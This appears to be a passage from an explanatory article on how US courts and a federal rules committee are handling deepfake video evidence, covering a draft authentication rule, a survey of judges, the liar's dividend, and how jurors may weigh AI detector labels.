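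The minutes attached to Furman's 2026 report mention two decisions that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, thought the draft would change. A New York appeals court excluded a video as insufficiently authenticated over deepfake concerns, and a dissenting judge objected that the majority was making parties prove that their evidence is not fake. Under the draft, the challenger would have to produce evidence first. A federal court in Virginia accepted a witness's testimony as sufficient despite a credible deepfake challenge. The draft would require more than that testimony after such a challenge.

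Neither the draft nor its note mentions detectors, so it is unclear whether a "fake" label from one would be enough to start the inquiry. The neighbour could try free detectors until one flagged the video, which might not take many attempts even if the video were genuine. A judge could guard against this by asking which other detectors he tried and how often the chosen one flags similar genuine recordings.

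If the inquiry went ahead, the woman's testimony alone would probably not meet the higher standard. The prosecution would need other evidence, such as the original file on her phone or an account from someone else in the car park. A police force that had treated the detector's label as a lead and collected the phone early would be in a much better position than one that had closed the complaint. The higher standard could also make a genuine video inadmissible if the original no longer existed.

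The committee has not yet proposed this rule either. In May it said it wanted to refine the text and hold it in reserve. The Justice Department's representative argued that the existing rules are adequate, since courts have dealt with edited photographs for years. She also predicted that judges would often excuse criminal defendants from giving advance notice of a deepfake claim. Another member noted that knowingly offering a deepfake is a crime, which is a deterrent. That member also described how a defendant might play a fake video of a prosecution witness at trial without warning. Capra replied that his draft would give the government more protection in that situation than it has now.

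The committee waited mainly because few courts are known to have dealt with possible deepfakes. It also considered a survey of federal trial judges. Of the 931 respondents, 15 (1.6%) reported encountering a deepfake challenge. Among the rest, 82% would require some initial showing before considering such a claim, and a narrow majority favoured amending the rules. The response rate was 45%, so judges who had encountered the problem may be over- or under-represented. The survey also counted challenges rather than fakes, so it would not include a convincing fake that nobody questioned.

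### What jurors make of a verdict

Jurors may also become too sceptical, distrusting a genuine video because they have heard that any video can be faked. This effect is known as the liar's dividend. The draft note on deepfakes argues that judges already have the power to limit it. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court held that a trial judge had properly excluded a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected it to the messages in that case. A judge could similarly stop the neighbour's lawyer from showing jurors unrelated deepfakes.

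Research on fingerprints gives some guidance on how to present an examiner's result. Garrett and Mitchell (2013), in *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence*, varied how an examiner described a match to lay people. The wording had little effect on participants' judgements of guilt. Participants gave the evidence less weight when the examiner admitted that an error was possible, but this effect was weaker when the examiner also explained the method.

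If jurors respond to detectors as they do to fingerprint evidence, the false-alarm rate will matter more than the choice between "likely fake" and "probably fake". A long explanation of how a neural network works could make the label more persuasive without making it more reliable. But the fingerprint result may not apply to detectors, because most people already trust fingerprints and may have weaker or more varied opinions about AI.

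Like jurors, the volunteers who judged faces and videos with a machine's advice had no forensic training. Many of them shifted their judgments towards machine labels that were right only half the time. Jurors also hear both sides, discuss the evidence and may see the original recording, but these advantages help only if someone in the courtroom can explain the label's weaknesses. Unlike an investigator who only uploaded the file, an examiner who wrote down the tool's error rates and an opinion formed without the tool can do this under cross-examination.
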